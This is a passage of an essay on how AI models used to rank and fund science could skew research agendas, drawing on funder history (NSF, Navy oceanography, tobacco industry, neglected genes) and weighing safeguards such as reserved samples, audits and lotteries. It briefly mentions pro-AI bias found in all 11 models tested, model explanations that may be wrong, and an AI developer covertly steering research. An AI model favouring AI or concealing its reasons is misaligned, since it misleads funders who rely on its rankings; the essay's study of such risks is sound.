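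Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that AI agents could generate and test huge numbers of theories that scientists now leave unexplored. Many sciences have enormous numbers of possible theories, such as the different ways of modifying Einstein's account of gravity, and human intuition leads scientists to only a few promising ones. But Jimenez and colleagues also warn that methods will become less varied when many groups consult the same models, and that the risk is greater if funders naively use AI to judge proposals too.

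Mathematics is the clearest case of AI solving problems that people had not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems across most broad areas of mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than disprove false conjectures.

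However, people had chosen those problems. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and the Riemann hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The results show that AI can carry out an existing agenda extremely well. They may also broaden it, since mathematicians whose problems are solved will have to find new ones. A health agency could not copy this approach, because it cannot run 4,000 trials to see which ones work.

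### Would a skewed agenda correct itself?

In the two-topic illustration, removing the cause of the imbalance would not undo it. Suppose that after three rounds the funders start funding each topic in proportion to its share. The larger topic would stay at 83%, because proportional funding preserves the existing split. To return it to 55% in another three rounds, funders would have to allocate money in proportion to the square root of each topic's share, giving the smaller topic more than its share, although real fields also have other ways to recover.

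Rival funders can limit this narrowing. Suppose a funder with a fifth of the money always divides it evenly between the two topics, while the others keep dividing theirs in proportion to the squares of the topics' shares. The larger topic then has 69% after three rounds instead of 83%, and levels off at about 89% instead of taking everything. This keeps some people working on the smaller topic, but restoring the balance would require more than half of all the money to be divided evenly. Scientists who avoid crowded topics to be first with a discovery have a similar effect. Both effects depend on some people judging differently from the majority, which is less likely if everyone uses similar models.

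Better models might find what earlier ones missed. They will probably make fewer mistakes about which studies are useful, and developers could train them to suggest a wider range of studies. GPT-5.4's narrow ideas suggest that a wider range won't come without effort. Models may also learn from a literature that earlier models helped to narrow. *Doom Researching* describes this as a loop in which models produce typical ideas, people publish work based on them, and the next models learn from that work.

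Cheaper experiments should help too. If studies cost a tenth as much, the health agency could fund 40 a year instead of four, and would reach subjects much further down its list. But costs will fall more in some fields than in others. A robot can run thousands of tests on proteins in a few months, while finding out whether a treatment prevents dementia means following people for years. So correction will probably be quickest in the subjects where AI already does well, and slowest in those most likely to be neglected.

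More research also doesn't necessarily bring more attention to neglected ideas. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Chu and Evans arguing that a flood of new papers makes scientists concentrate on papers that are already well known. Readers can't keep up, so authors take a risk if they depart from familiar work. AI that helps everyone write more papers could make this worse.

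Scientists have traditionally discovered that they were asking the wrong questions through anomalies, which are results that the accepted theory can't explain. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason not to rely on them. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth dealt with each wrong prediction by adding another small circle to a planet's path. Their predictions stayed about as accurate as those of the rival theory, in which the planets circled the Sun. The rival theory's advantage was that it was much simpler. A model rewarded only for accurate predictions could absorb anomalies in the same way, and the people using it might never see a reason to look for a different theory.

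Outside checks may also become less independent. *The Industrialization of Research* argues that science corrects itself because the people who produce results and the people who check them have different training, equipment and incentives. If the same model proposes a hypothesis, analyses the data and reviews the paper, its blind spots affect all three stages. The essay also points out that many important discoveries, including penicillin and the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, came from work that no central plan called for. These examples are hard to weigh because nobody records all the unplanned work that led nowhere, but they do show that a field loses something when everyone works from one list of priorities, even a good one.

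### What lasts after a change of mind

If funders do notice that they have neglected something, how fast they can return to it depends on what the earlier choices left behind.

*The Industrialization of Research* warns that political priorities change with each government, but the facilities built for them remain and limit what later scientists can do. A laboratory designed to test thousands of small molecules can't easily switch to studying how patients live at home. The warning applies less to AI hardware, which the essay says becomes obsolete within three to five years. Each replacement gives funders a chance to reconsider, though they may just buy newer versions of the same thing.

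Lost skills are probably harder to replace than equipment. If an AI system can do a doctoral student's work in hours, universities may train fewer students, which in time will leave fewer people able to recognise the system's mistakes. Hao and colleagues found that research teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. But the juniors who used AI were more likely than other juniors to end up leading research, so the effect on the supply of experienced scientists isn't clear. A funder can end a line of research in one budget. Training people to restart it may take ten years or more, and they can learn its tacit skills only while there is still someone to teach them.

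Some observations are possible only for a limited time. Boa Sr, the last fluent speaker of Aka-Bo, a language of the Andaman Islands, died in 2010. Linguists had recorded her in the preceding years, and later funding could not have produced those recordings. Australia's gastric-brooding frogs swallowed their eggs and raised their young in the stomach, which stopped producing acid. Scientists had begun to study how this worked, hoping to find ulcer treatments, when the frogs disappeared in the 1980s.

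A ranking that ignores such deadlines can put studies in the wrong order even if every score is correct. Suppose the health agency can fund one study this year and another next year. One is worth 10 units whenever it is done. The other is worth 8 but has a one-in-four chance of being impossible by next year. Funding the higher-scoring study first gives an expected total of 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 16 units, while the opposite order gives 18. The software could make this calculation if somebody entered the deadline. For example, its data would have to show that in five years the agency could still run a trial of an asthma drug, but could no longer collect infant blood samples from children born this year.

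A model is also likely to underrate some of these observations for the same reasons they are urgent. Few people have written about a language with three speakers left, so a model has little text from which to learn what linguists might find in it. If the model's developers test it only on widely spoken languages, they won't detect this gap. Better models and more funding may be available a decade later, but by then the last speakers may have died.

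## What earlier funders' interests did to scientific knowledge

Human funders have also left subjects unstudied for decades, and historians and statisticians have documented some of the effects. People have argued for about as long over who should decide what gets studied.

### Scientists or elected politicians

During the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush ran the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which spent nearly half a billion dollars on projects including radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. *NSF and postwar US science* (Blevins, 2020) describes the argument over what should follow it. Bush wanted the government to keep paying for research in peacetime and scientists to keep control of it. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, wanted elected politicians to have more say, although he readily admitted his "utter, absolute ignorance" of science,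 according to Wilson Quarterly's *Changed Partnership*.

Under Bush's plan, a committee of scientists would choose the director of a new research foundation. The president could appoint the committee but would have little influence over its priorities. Kilgore wanted the president to appoint the director so that the foundation's goals would be decided democratically, as JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* explains. The two camps also disagreed about patents, the social sciences and how widely to spread the money across the country. Wartime contracts had greatly favoured the industrial Northeast and already strong universities such as MIT and Harvard.

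Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 as a compromise between two camps that had argued over the agency for nearly five years. The president would appoint its director, who would share decisions with a board of 24 people from the scientific community. The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission had 90% of the $1 billion federal research budget in 1949–50. Congress gave the NSF $225,000 for its first year, equal to about 0.02% of that budget.

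Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that no central authority, elected or not, should direct science. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces will fit together, but if they work in sight of one another, each can respond whenever somebody else places a piece. A single director would reduce the group to what one person could manage.

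Polanyi also argued that nobody can steer basic science towards practical ends, because its uses are unpredictable. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

In Polanyi's most relevant example, from 1945, the committee that advised on grants to British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, to identify neglected subjects. Committees of eminent scientists drew up lists. Polanyi helped with the one for chemistry and thought the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations for new research schools, including one in analytical chemistry. Polanyi was a professor of chemistry at Manchester, but nobody mentioned that recommendation to him.

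Polanyi claimed too much when he concluded the Society had proved that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices. The Society sent its recommendations without money, and Polanyi doesn't say whether the subjects on the lists later turned out to deserve support. The episode suggests that a list of gaps changes little unless money or people come with it, and that would be true of a model's list too.

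The jigsaw comparison involves only one puzzle, so it also leaves out a funder's main problem, which is deciding whether a different puzzle matters more.

### Why a field cannot judge its own worth

In his 1963 essay "Criteria for Scientific Choice", reprinted in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed two kinds of criteria for choosing which research to support. The internal criteria are whether the field is ready for progress and whether its researchers are competent, which only specialists can judge. The external criteria concern why the work should be done at all, and cover its technological merit, its social merit and its scientific merit, which Weinberg defines as how much it contributes to neighbouring fields.

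Weinberg argues that a field's own specialists can't establish that it meets the external criteria, because they share the same enthusiasms and unstated assumptions. A panel of oceanographers can identify the best oceanographers, but it will nearly always recommend more oceanography. On such a panel, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Journal review has a similar limit, because referees check whether a paper follows the field's rules, not whether those rules are good. Evidence of competence can't show that a field meets the criteria either, because a rival field can supply the same kind of evidence. Weinberg proposed adding people from neighbouring fields to every panel.

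Weinberg applied the criteria to high-energy physics, which studies subatomic particles. The field had excellent people and plenty of interesting work. But he knew of few discoveries in it that helped the rest of science, thought its direct benefit to human welfare was "essentially nil", and worried about the talent it took from other fields. In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), Victor Weisskopf, then head of the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, accepted all three external criteria but disagreed with Weinberg on another important point.

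Outsiders can also misjudge a field. Weinberg conceded that people often see how one science bears on another only long after the original discoveries. Nobody guessed at first that nuclear magnetic resonance would become important for working out chemical structures. He was therefore happy for society to support small-scale science that failed every external test, and applied the criteria only to expensive projects.

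Weinberg also gave high marks to nuclear energy, his own field, but admitted he was biased. He thought a tenth of the effort going into manned spaceflight could, within 10 or 15 years, produce breeder reactors able to supply energy for millions of years. Such reactors are still rare more than 60 years later, so his optimism is a decent example of the problem he described.

A model's uncertainty is an internal criterion in Weinberg's sense. It may indicate where the model would learn most, but not why that would be worth learning. EPIG, a score that targets chosen predictions, is closer to an external criterion because someone has to decide which predictions matter.

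### The Navy and the ocean

During the Cold War, the US Navy was the main funder of American marine research. It needed to hide its own submarines and find the enemy's, so it wanted to know how sound travels through water and what the sea floor looks like. The historian Naomi Oreskes traced the consequences in her 2021 book *Science on a Mission*. Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023), in a review also titled *Science on a Mission*, sort these consequences into six kinds, including effects on the choice of questions, the design of instruments, and the way scientists later described their own motives.

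Much important knowledge came from this money. Sonar had trouble with the thermocline, a layer in which the water's temperature changes rapidly with depth. The Navy's interest in this layer led oceanographers to study something that, in Oreskes's words, "just about everyone else had ignored", and then to a major theory of how deep water circulates. The Navy paid for Alvin, a small research submarine, with warfare and rescue in mind, and scientists later used it for basic research. Deep-sea work done for the Navy's purposes also led to the discovery of hydrothermal vents, which are hot springs on the ocean floor.

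Naval funding also advanced plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, but naval secrecy slowed its acceptance. Only American citizens could get clearance to see the classified data, so oceanographers could not discuss the evidence with most other scientists. Some who mapped the ocean floor got around the rules by publishing blurred versions that showed the overall picture without the details.

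Life in the sea received much less attention. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* reports that in 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin to study giant squid. The Navy had other priorities, and nobody photographed a live giant squid in the deep sea until 2004, though Alvin might not have found one either.

A more serious gap was that earlier funders had paid for almost no research on whether the Navy's own technology harmed marine animals. This later hindered climate research. Oceanographers wanted to measure ocean warming by timing sounds sent across the ocean, but they first had to investigate whether the noise would harm marine mammals because of public and political pressure.

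Without the Navy, oceanography might have had far less money and learned less about everything, including squid, so the case isn't evidence that funding for a mission leaves science worse off overall. It does show that a dominant funder can get excellent answers to its own questions while leaving its own side effects unexamined. If the health agency paid mainly for data its model needed, the equivalent gap would be a lack of research on whether relying on the model harms patients.

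Scientists' own accounts may not reveal this kind of influence. Oceanographers often said that they had only pretended their projects had military uses to get funding. Oreskes argues that they more often did the opposite, and later played down how far military interests had motivated their work. Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that this is a problem for anyone who hopes to manage such influence by asking scientists to declare their values.

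### The convenience of familiar genes

No single funder caused the neglect of most human genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) report that half of the publications cover just 5% of the roughly 20,000 human genes that carry instructions for proteins. To find out why, they collected 430 chemical, physical and biological features of 12,948 genes and trained a statistical model to predict how many papers each gene had.

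The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers, and using just 15 features gave 0.61. These included a gene's length and how abundant its products are in various tissues. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 made a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, to the model raised the correlation to 0.87.

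Genes that scientists studied early continued to receive more attention for decades. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues also tried to predict how much money NIH had spent on each gene.

| Information used to predict NIH spending | Rank correlation with real spending |
|---|---|
| Features of the gene, and when scientists first reported on related genes in other species | 0.70 |
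| The same, plus known links to diseases | 0.73 |
| Known links to diseases alone | 0.43 |

Links to disease therefore added very little. The 0.43 figure may exaggerate their importance, because scientists find more disease links for the genes they already study.

New technology hasn't ended the focus on well-known genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined experiments that test thousands of genes at once, regardless of which ones researchers favour. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed their activity in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. A title can't list thousands of genes, but those named were much better known than the rest. Three other kinds of experiment showed the same pattern, and later papers citing these studies also focused mostly on well-known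 genes.

So the experiments found the neglected genes, and the scientists left them out when they wrote up the results. Fear that their papers would be ignored doesn't seem to justify this. Richardson and colleagues found that papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations since 2001, though among papers reporting these large experiments, a focus on less-studied genes made no clear difference to citations.

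Even an emergency may not stop scientists from favoring familiar subjects. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that early in the pandemic, scientists passed over genes that large experiments had linked to the disease if those genes had been little studied before. The paper could not yet establish how important each gene was.

More recent figures show little improvement. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every protein gets equal attention and 1 if a single protein gets all of it. The coefficient fell from 0.87 in 2013 to 0.85 in 2022. Both values are based on running totals, which can only change slowly. But proteins with more papers by 2013 also tended to gain more afterwards, with a correlation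 of 0.94.

Some of the neglect may be reasonable. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. The typical gene in the sample was about a quarter as active as the typical gene in the most-studied group and worked in a narrower range of tissues. The sample also contained more recently evolved genes, which often have no counterpart in laboratory animals. Genes with these traits are harder to study, and some probably matter less. Still, when Stoeger and colleagues checked, 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication, and 83% of those already had data that could help someone plan an experiment.

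A model that ranked genes by its uncertainty would probably put many neglected genes near the top, which is a point in favour of using one. But scientists already had lists of such genes from their own experiments and did not follow them up. A language model that learned biology mostly from titles and abstracts would also learn much less about the genes they leave out.

### Tobacco companies and other causes of disease

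By the early 1950s, good evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American cigarette companies announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for research into tobacco and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, awarded roughly $300 million in grants. Many went to respected scientists for sound work on subjects such as genetics, viruses and the basic biology of cancer, but little of that work tested whether cigarettes cause disease.

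Internal documents that emerged decades later, mostly through lawsuits, show the purpose. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the tobacco industry's lobbying group described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", which included calling for more research. In 2006, a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking.

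The scientists did not have to be dishonest, or even wrong about smoking. In a study published in 1991, K. Michael Cummings and others surveyed researchers with Council grants and found that the great majority believed smoking was addictive and caused fatal diseases. Some of the industry's money also funded excellent science. Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds supported Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease.

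A funder can skew scientific knowledge without producing a single false result. Suppose public funders pay for 40 studies of the causes of lung disease, 20 on smoking and 20 on everything else. A tobacco company then pays for 60 more studies, all accurate and all on other causes. Smoking's share of the research falls from 50% to 20%. Anyone who judged a cause's importance by the number of papers about it would now underrate smoking, and a model trained on those papers might do the same. Checking each paper for errors would not reveal the skew, because it comes from which topics were studied.

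The tobacco industry's money had a more obvious effect where the industry needed a particular answer. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. A funder could detect that kind of bias by comparing conclusions. A sponsor that pays for true answers to other questions is much harder to detect, and an AI developer that wanted to steer research would probably find that method safer too.

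### Diseases with little demand for research

Health research also follows demand from places that can afford it. In *Global distribution of research efforts*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) compared 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with the burden of 16 groups of diseases, measured in DALYs, or lost years of healthy life. Cancer and neurological disorders had a larger share of the papers than of the burden. Heart disease, respiratory infections, and disorders of mothers and newborns had a smaller share. Diseases that mainly affect North America, Europe and Oceania, where research is most intensive, tended to be overrepresented in the papers relative to their burden.

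The total mismatch fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, but changes in research contributed almost nothing to the decline. Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the trend with each disease's share of research fixed at its 1999 level and got nearly the same line. When they fixed the burden instead and let research change, the mismatch did not fall at all. It fell because infections and other conditions concentrated in poorer regions had become less common, while the burden of heart disease had grown and spread. Looking for a delayed response of up to ten years made no difference, and basic and clinical research were equally unresponsive.

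COVID-19 was the exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from about 8% of the global burden in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and their share of research rose from 3% to between 12% and 14%. So funders and scientists can move quickly between diseases when governments want them to, even if the scientists then return to familiar genes.

If past trends continue, the mismatch between research and disease burden will grow by about 50% between 2021 and 2050. Cuts in US funding abroad could speed up that growth. American public money supported about 20% of the papers led by researchers in sub-Saharan Africa, and 41% of those on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region to increase the share of its research on the infections, nutritional deficiencies and birth-related disorders that burden it most.

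More detailed studies find similar gaps. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* looked at five eye diseases. Cataract and refractive disorders, such as short sight, accounted for 90.1% of the burden but 53.0% of the papers. Glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration accounted for 9.0% of the burden and 45.8% of the papers, which is nearly nine times as many papers for the same burden. For dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, *Global disparities in dengue, climate, and extreme weather research* found somewhat more research in countries with a heavier burden, but not in those where cases were rising fastest.

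Matching research to burden is a crude goal, though. Glasses correct most short sight, and surgery removes cataracts, so many people with these conditions need treatment more than a discovery. Value of information would measure the health that a study could save, which may be small for a common disease that doctors already know how to treat. The failure to respond to changes is harder to excuse, because it would be surprising if the most useful division of research in 1999 were still the most useful 20 years later, after the diseases had changed so much.

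A health agency's model could make this worse or better, depending on whether it can detect how little data it has from places with few hospitals and little research.

### What changes when a leading scientist dies

Scientists themselves can keep a field on one course without controlling its budget. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. They compared these scientists' research areas with similar areas whose leading figures were still alive.

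After a leading scientist died early, their collaborators published much less in the area, while other scientists published about 8% more. The additional papers came mostly from people who had not worked in the area before. These papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. This is fairly strong evidence that the leader's presence had kept good work out, because the timing of an early death has little to do with whether a field is ready for new ideas.

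Few of these scientists seem to have blocked newcomers directly through grant committees or journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a famous figure in that person's own field. Newcomers also stayed away more often when the leader's former collaborators held influential positions, or when researchers in the area were closely connected and agreed on its approach. An agenda can therefore outlast the person who set it. Even where newcomers did enter, the 8% increase was modest.

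A widely used model could discourage outsiders in a similar way if applicants stopped proposing work they expected it to rate badly. Companies replace models much faster than fields replace their leaders, which should give outsiders more openings. But a new model from the same company, trained on mostly the same papers, may rate proposals similarly to the old one, as a former leader's collaborators might.

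### Comparing one model with many funders

Human funders usually had three advantages over a single model: there were several of them, they stated their aims, and people could question them. None of these advantages protected science as well as one might hope.

Having rival funders helped limit the influence of a single sponsor's interests. The NSF paid for observatories that were open to astronomers from any institution, at a time when the military dominated federal research money. But many separate funders and laboratories still neglected the same genes, because they relied on the same tools and earlier papers. If most funders used the same AI model, science could have both problems. The model's maker might have an interest in certain data, as the Navy did, and those funders would all inherit the model's blind spots. The narrowing already measured in AI-assisted science makes shared blind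 spots more plausible, but doesn't establish that they would occur.

Critics could use the Navy's stated mission to predict what research it would neglect, because the mission was public and true. They couldn't rely on the tobacco companies' stated aim, which was false. With a model, even its developer may not know why it ranks one study above another, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. But a researcher can give a model the same proposal a thousand times and change one detail each time, which nobody could have done with a Navy official.

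Questioning human funders often took a very long time. The tobacco industry's plans stayed hidden for about 40 years until lawsuits exposed them, and military secrecy kept some oceanographers from seeing the data they needed. An agency with access to an AI model can test it in an afternoon. But if the company keeps the training data and instructions secret, or changes the model without notice, outsiders will lack information they need, much as those oceanographers did.

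Comparing a model's agenda with a neutral one would also be unfair, since no funder has ever had a neutral agenda. People produced all of these distortions without AI. Skew is therefore a reason to reject a model's recommendations only if it is worse than the skew in the choices they would replace, or harder to correct.

For some subjects, researchers could make that comparison now. They could ask a model to divide a health research budget, then measure how poorly the split matches disease burden, the way Schmallenbach and colleagues did for research directed by humans. They could also count how many of the gene studies it recommends concern the 5% of genes that already account for half of the papers. Oceanography has no comparable standard, because nobody knows what share of the money marine biology should have received. Neither measurement would detect a sponsor like the tobacco industry,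 whose grants looked like ordinary good science until people read the industry's memos.

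## Safeguards and what they cost

A funder can limit the harm from a skewed list, even without knowing exactly how it is skewed, by keeping some money and some decisions out of the model's control. This usually means giving up studies the model ranked higher, or taking up people's time.

### A reserved share for representative data

One option is to spend a fixed share of the budget on a representative sample, in which cases appear in the same proportions as in the population of interest. This addresses the failure in the straight-line example, where the software measured only at the two ends of the range and missed the curve between them.

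Suppose a fraction e of all observations comes from a representative sample and the model selects the rest. Let p be the share of some kind of case in the population, and q its share in the data the model selects. Its expected share of all the data is then

ep + (1 − e)q,

which is at least ep, because q can't be negative. The data can therefore under-represent any kind of case by a factor of at most p ÷ ep, or 1/e. With a 10% reserve, that factor is 10. If infants are 1% of patients, they will make up at least 0.1% of the data on average, even if the model never asks for one. For the same reason, the reserve caps C, the multiplier for unrepresentative data in the error limit that Tang and colleagues proved, at 1/e.

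The reserve improves the model's predictions much less. If 10% of the readings in that example are spread evenly and the rest stay at the ends, the fitted line drops only from 1 to 0.93, and the mean squared error falls from 0.533 to 0.449. Even with half the readings spread evenly, the error is 0.20, more than twice that of the best straight line.

But the reserve is very likely to reveal that something is wrong. Two of the 20 readings would now be at random points. Each has an 84% chance of missing the model's original prediction by more than three times the assumed measurement error, so the chance that at least one does is 97%. If the relationship had been a straight line all along, the researcher would have needed only about 7% more readings to measure the slope equally well.

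After discovering the problem, the researcher can weight each reading by how common its setting is in the population compared with the data. Tang and colleagues report that this has worked well in earlier research. Here it recovers the best straight line, but only by ignoring the readings at the ends, since an even spread includes almost none exactly there. With 200 readings, only the 20 interior ones would determine the line, and the expected error would be about 0.10. It would be better to plot those 20 readings, see the curve and change the model.

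Someone has to compare the reserve with predictions made beforehand, or the warning may go unnoticed. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built this step into an automated system that studies robot navigation in simulation. Before each experiment, the system records its prediction and the result that would count against it, and it can't edit either afterwards. About three-quarters of its hypotheses failed by these standards. Zhang and colleagues credit the system's structure with keeping it from endlessly refining its best result, as an earlier system had done. They didn't test a version without the records, though, so the evidence for this explanation is fairly weak.

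A reserve has limits too. If an illness affects one person in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 90% chance of including nobody with it. A sample drawn from hospital records will miss people who never reach a hospital, and data that don't cover damp housing won't reveal its effects. The agency would do better to sample from a population register and pay for some open-ended interviews, which cost more per person. It could also store blood samples for questions nobody has thought of yet. In basic physics or mathematics, it isn't clear what a representative sample of questions would be.

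### Checking what the model rejects

A funder that uses a model to screen proposals sees how the accepted ones turn out, but learns little about the rejected ones. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, measured what two automated screens would have missed in an Indian national programme. A committee had sent 323 of 959 proposals on to expert review. One screen used a language model, and the other used keyword lists that people had written to match the programme's priorities. The last column of the table shows how many of the committee's choices a funder would expect to lose by removing the same number of proposals at random.

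| Screen | Proposals removed | Committee's choices lost | Expected loss at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 589 | 68 | 198 |
| Language model | 715 | 175 | 241 |

The language model screened out more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted. This shows that a funder could adopt a newer, more sophisticated screen, get worse results than a list of keywords would give, and not find out unless it checked. The result isn't a fair test of current AI, because Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model and added strict rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases.

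The cheapest check is to have people review some of the model's decisions. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes such an audit at a programme that supports social ventures. Staff reviewed a model's decisions to pass or fail 80 applications and agreed with 70 of them. In eight of the ten disagreements, the model had passed applications that staff would have failed. The other two were rejections, and staff later decided that the model had been right about one. However, this audit compares the model with people's opinions, and reviewers of research proposals agree with one another only weakly.

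A funder can only find out whether the work it rejected was any good by funding some of it. It could choose a few low-ranked proposals at random, fund them and compare their results with those of the proposals it would have funded anyway. No funder seems to have tried this with a model's rejections, but something similar happened in 2009, when the American stimulus package gave NIH unexpected money for projects that had narrowly missed funding under human review.

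Studies of projects that NIH funded below its usual cutoff have had mixed results. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 165 such grants for heart, lung and blood research. Per dollar, their citation impact was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had qualified normally. *Project selection in NIH* (2015) compared stimulus projects with regularly funded ones and found that the regular ones were of higher quality on average. The first comparison adjusts for cost, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. NIH did not choose the extra projects at random in either case, so they may have been the best of those below the cutoff.

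A random audit can take years to yield much evidence. In the earlier triage example, a model flagged 100 of 1,000 applications for rejection, and about nine of those were among the best 200. If the funder paid for five of the 100 at random each year, it would have a 62% chance of picking none of the nine in a given year. After ten years it would have funded 50 flagged proposals and could expect four or five good ones. By then, however, it would have changed its model several times. A larger sample could go to full expert review, mixed in with ordinary applications so that the reviewers don't know which ones the model flagged. The funder could then reserve its audit grants for a smaller number.

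The health agency funds four studies a year, so even one audit study would take a quarter of its budget. It would have to share the cost with other agencies that use the same model, or audit with small pilot studies.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

Some funders already use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government agency to do this, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). Wang reports that applicants to the council's scheme favoured the lottery by roughly two to one.

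A lottery stops a funder from treating a tiny difference in a model's scores as a real difference in merit. It also makes different funders' choices less alike. If 100 funders each draw lots between two equally ranked topics, they will split roughly evenly, even if they all use the same model's ranking. A lottery can't help a proposal that the model has already removed, so people should set the quality threshold, or at least audit it.

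The British Academy runs the largest British trial, and has used a lottery for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences since 2022. About 60% of applications pass the quality check and enter the draw. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 per round to more than 1,100 in the latest round. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications rose almost as much, from 13% to 19%. Most of the change therefore came from who applied, not from the draw.

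In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said he had not anticipated this effect. He also said that ideas which "go against the stream" were now more likely to win support. The second change would matter more for the research agenda, but Shah gave no figures for it. The Academy doesn't yet know whether the research is better or worse and has extended the trial to 2028, partly to find out.

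A German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching selects applicants by lottery before reviewing full proposals. In 2024 it received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500, invited full proposals from those applicants and funded 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process took €4.19 million worth of people's time. They estimate that conventional review would have taken €13.13 million, even allowing for applicants who wouldn't have written a full proposal, so the lottery cut the cost by 68%. These figures rely on applicants' own estimates of their hours and of how likely they would have been to submit a full proposal. Women received about 47% of awards, up from 38% in 2022, but the foundation used a first-come, first-served system that year, so the comparison isn't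 with ordinary peer review.

Selecting proposals by random draw is an alternative to screening them with AI. It also protects reviewers from a flood of proposals, and it doesn't share any AI model's blind spots. However, it is as likely to discard an excellent idea as a poor one. Applicants were almost evenly split on whether they preferred it to the conventional process, and only about a quarter expected it to improve the quality of funded projects.

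Wang's main study gives some idea of how much is lost by choosing papers at random. It covers 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which later appeared elsewhere. If the organisers had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have beaten a random draw by 6.6 percentile points in later citations (95% interval 4.1 to 8.7). This loss is moderate, and it should be smaller if the draw is limited to papers with similar scores. Papers on popular topics also tend to be cited more, so citations may understate the value of the unusual work that a lottery is meant to protect.

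*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the usual lottery, which gives every proposal above the threshold the same chance, can reject a clearly better proposal and fund a clearly worse one. The obvious fix is to fund the clear winners outright and draw only among proposals that reviewers can't separate, but there may be few clear winners. Wang cites an Australian analysis which estimated that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers, and that only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have won every time.

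### Asking more than one model

Consulting several companies' models is inexpensive and makes it easier to notice when one favours its maker. It adds less variety than a funder might hope. Tang and Yang found that combining models closed only about a third of the gap in breadth between AI ideas and human papers. Averaging the models' answers also won't remove an error they share, such as the pro-AI bias that appeared in all 11 models in the salary experiment.

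Combining a model with a different kind of method may work better. In the Indian programme, the language model and the keyword lists agreed on 67% of the proposals, compared with about 56% expected by chance. If the programme had removed only the proposals that both screens rejected, it would have removed 495 instead of the 715 the language model rejected, and lost at most 68 of the committee's choices instead of 175. People would have had to read 220 more proposals.

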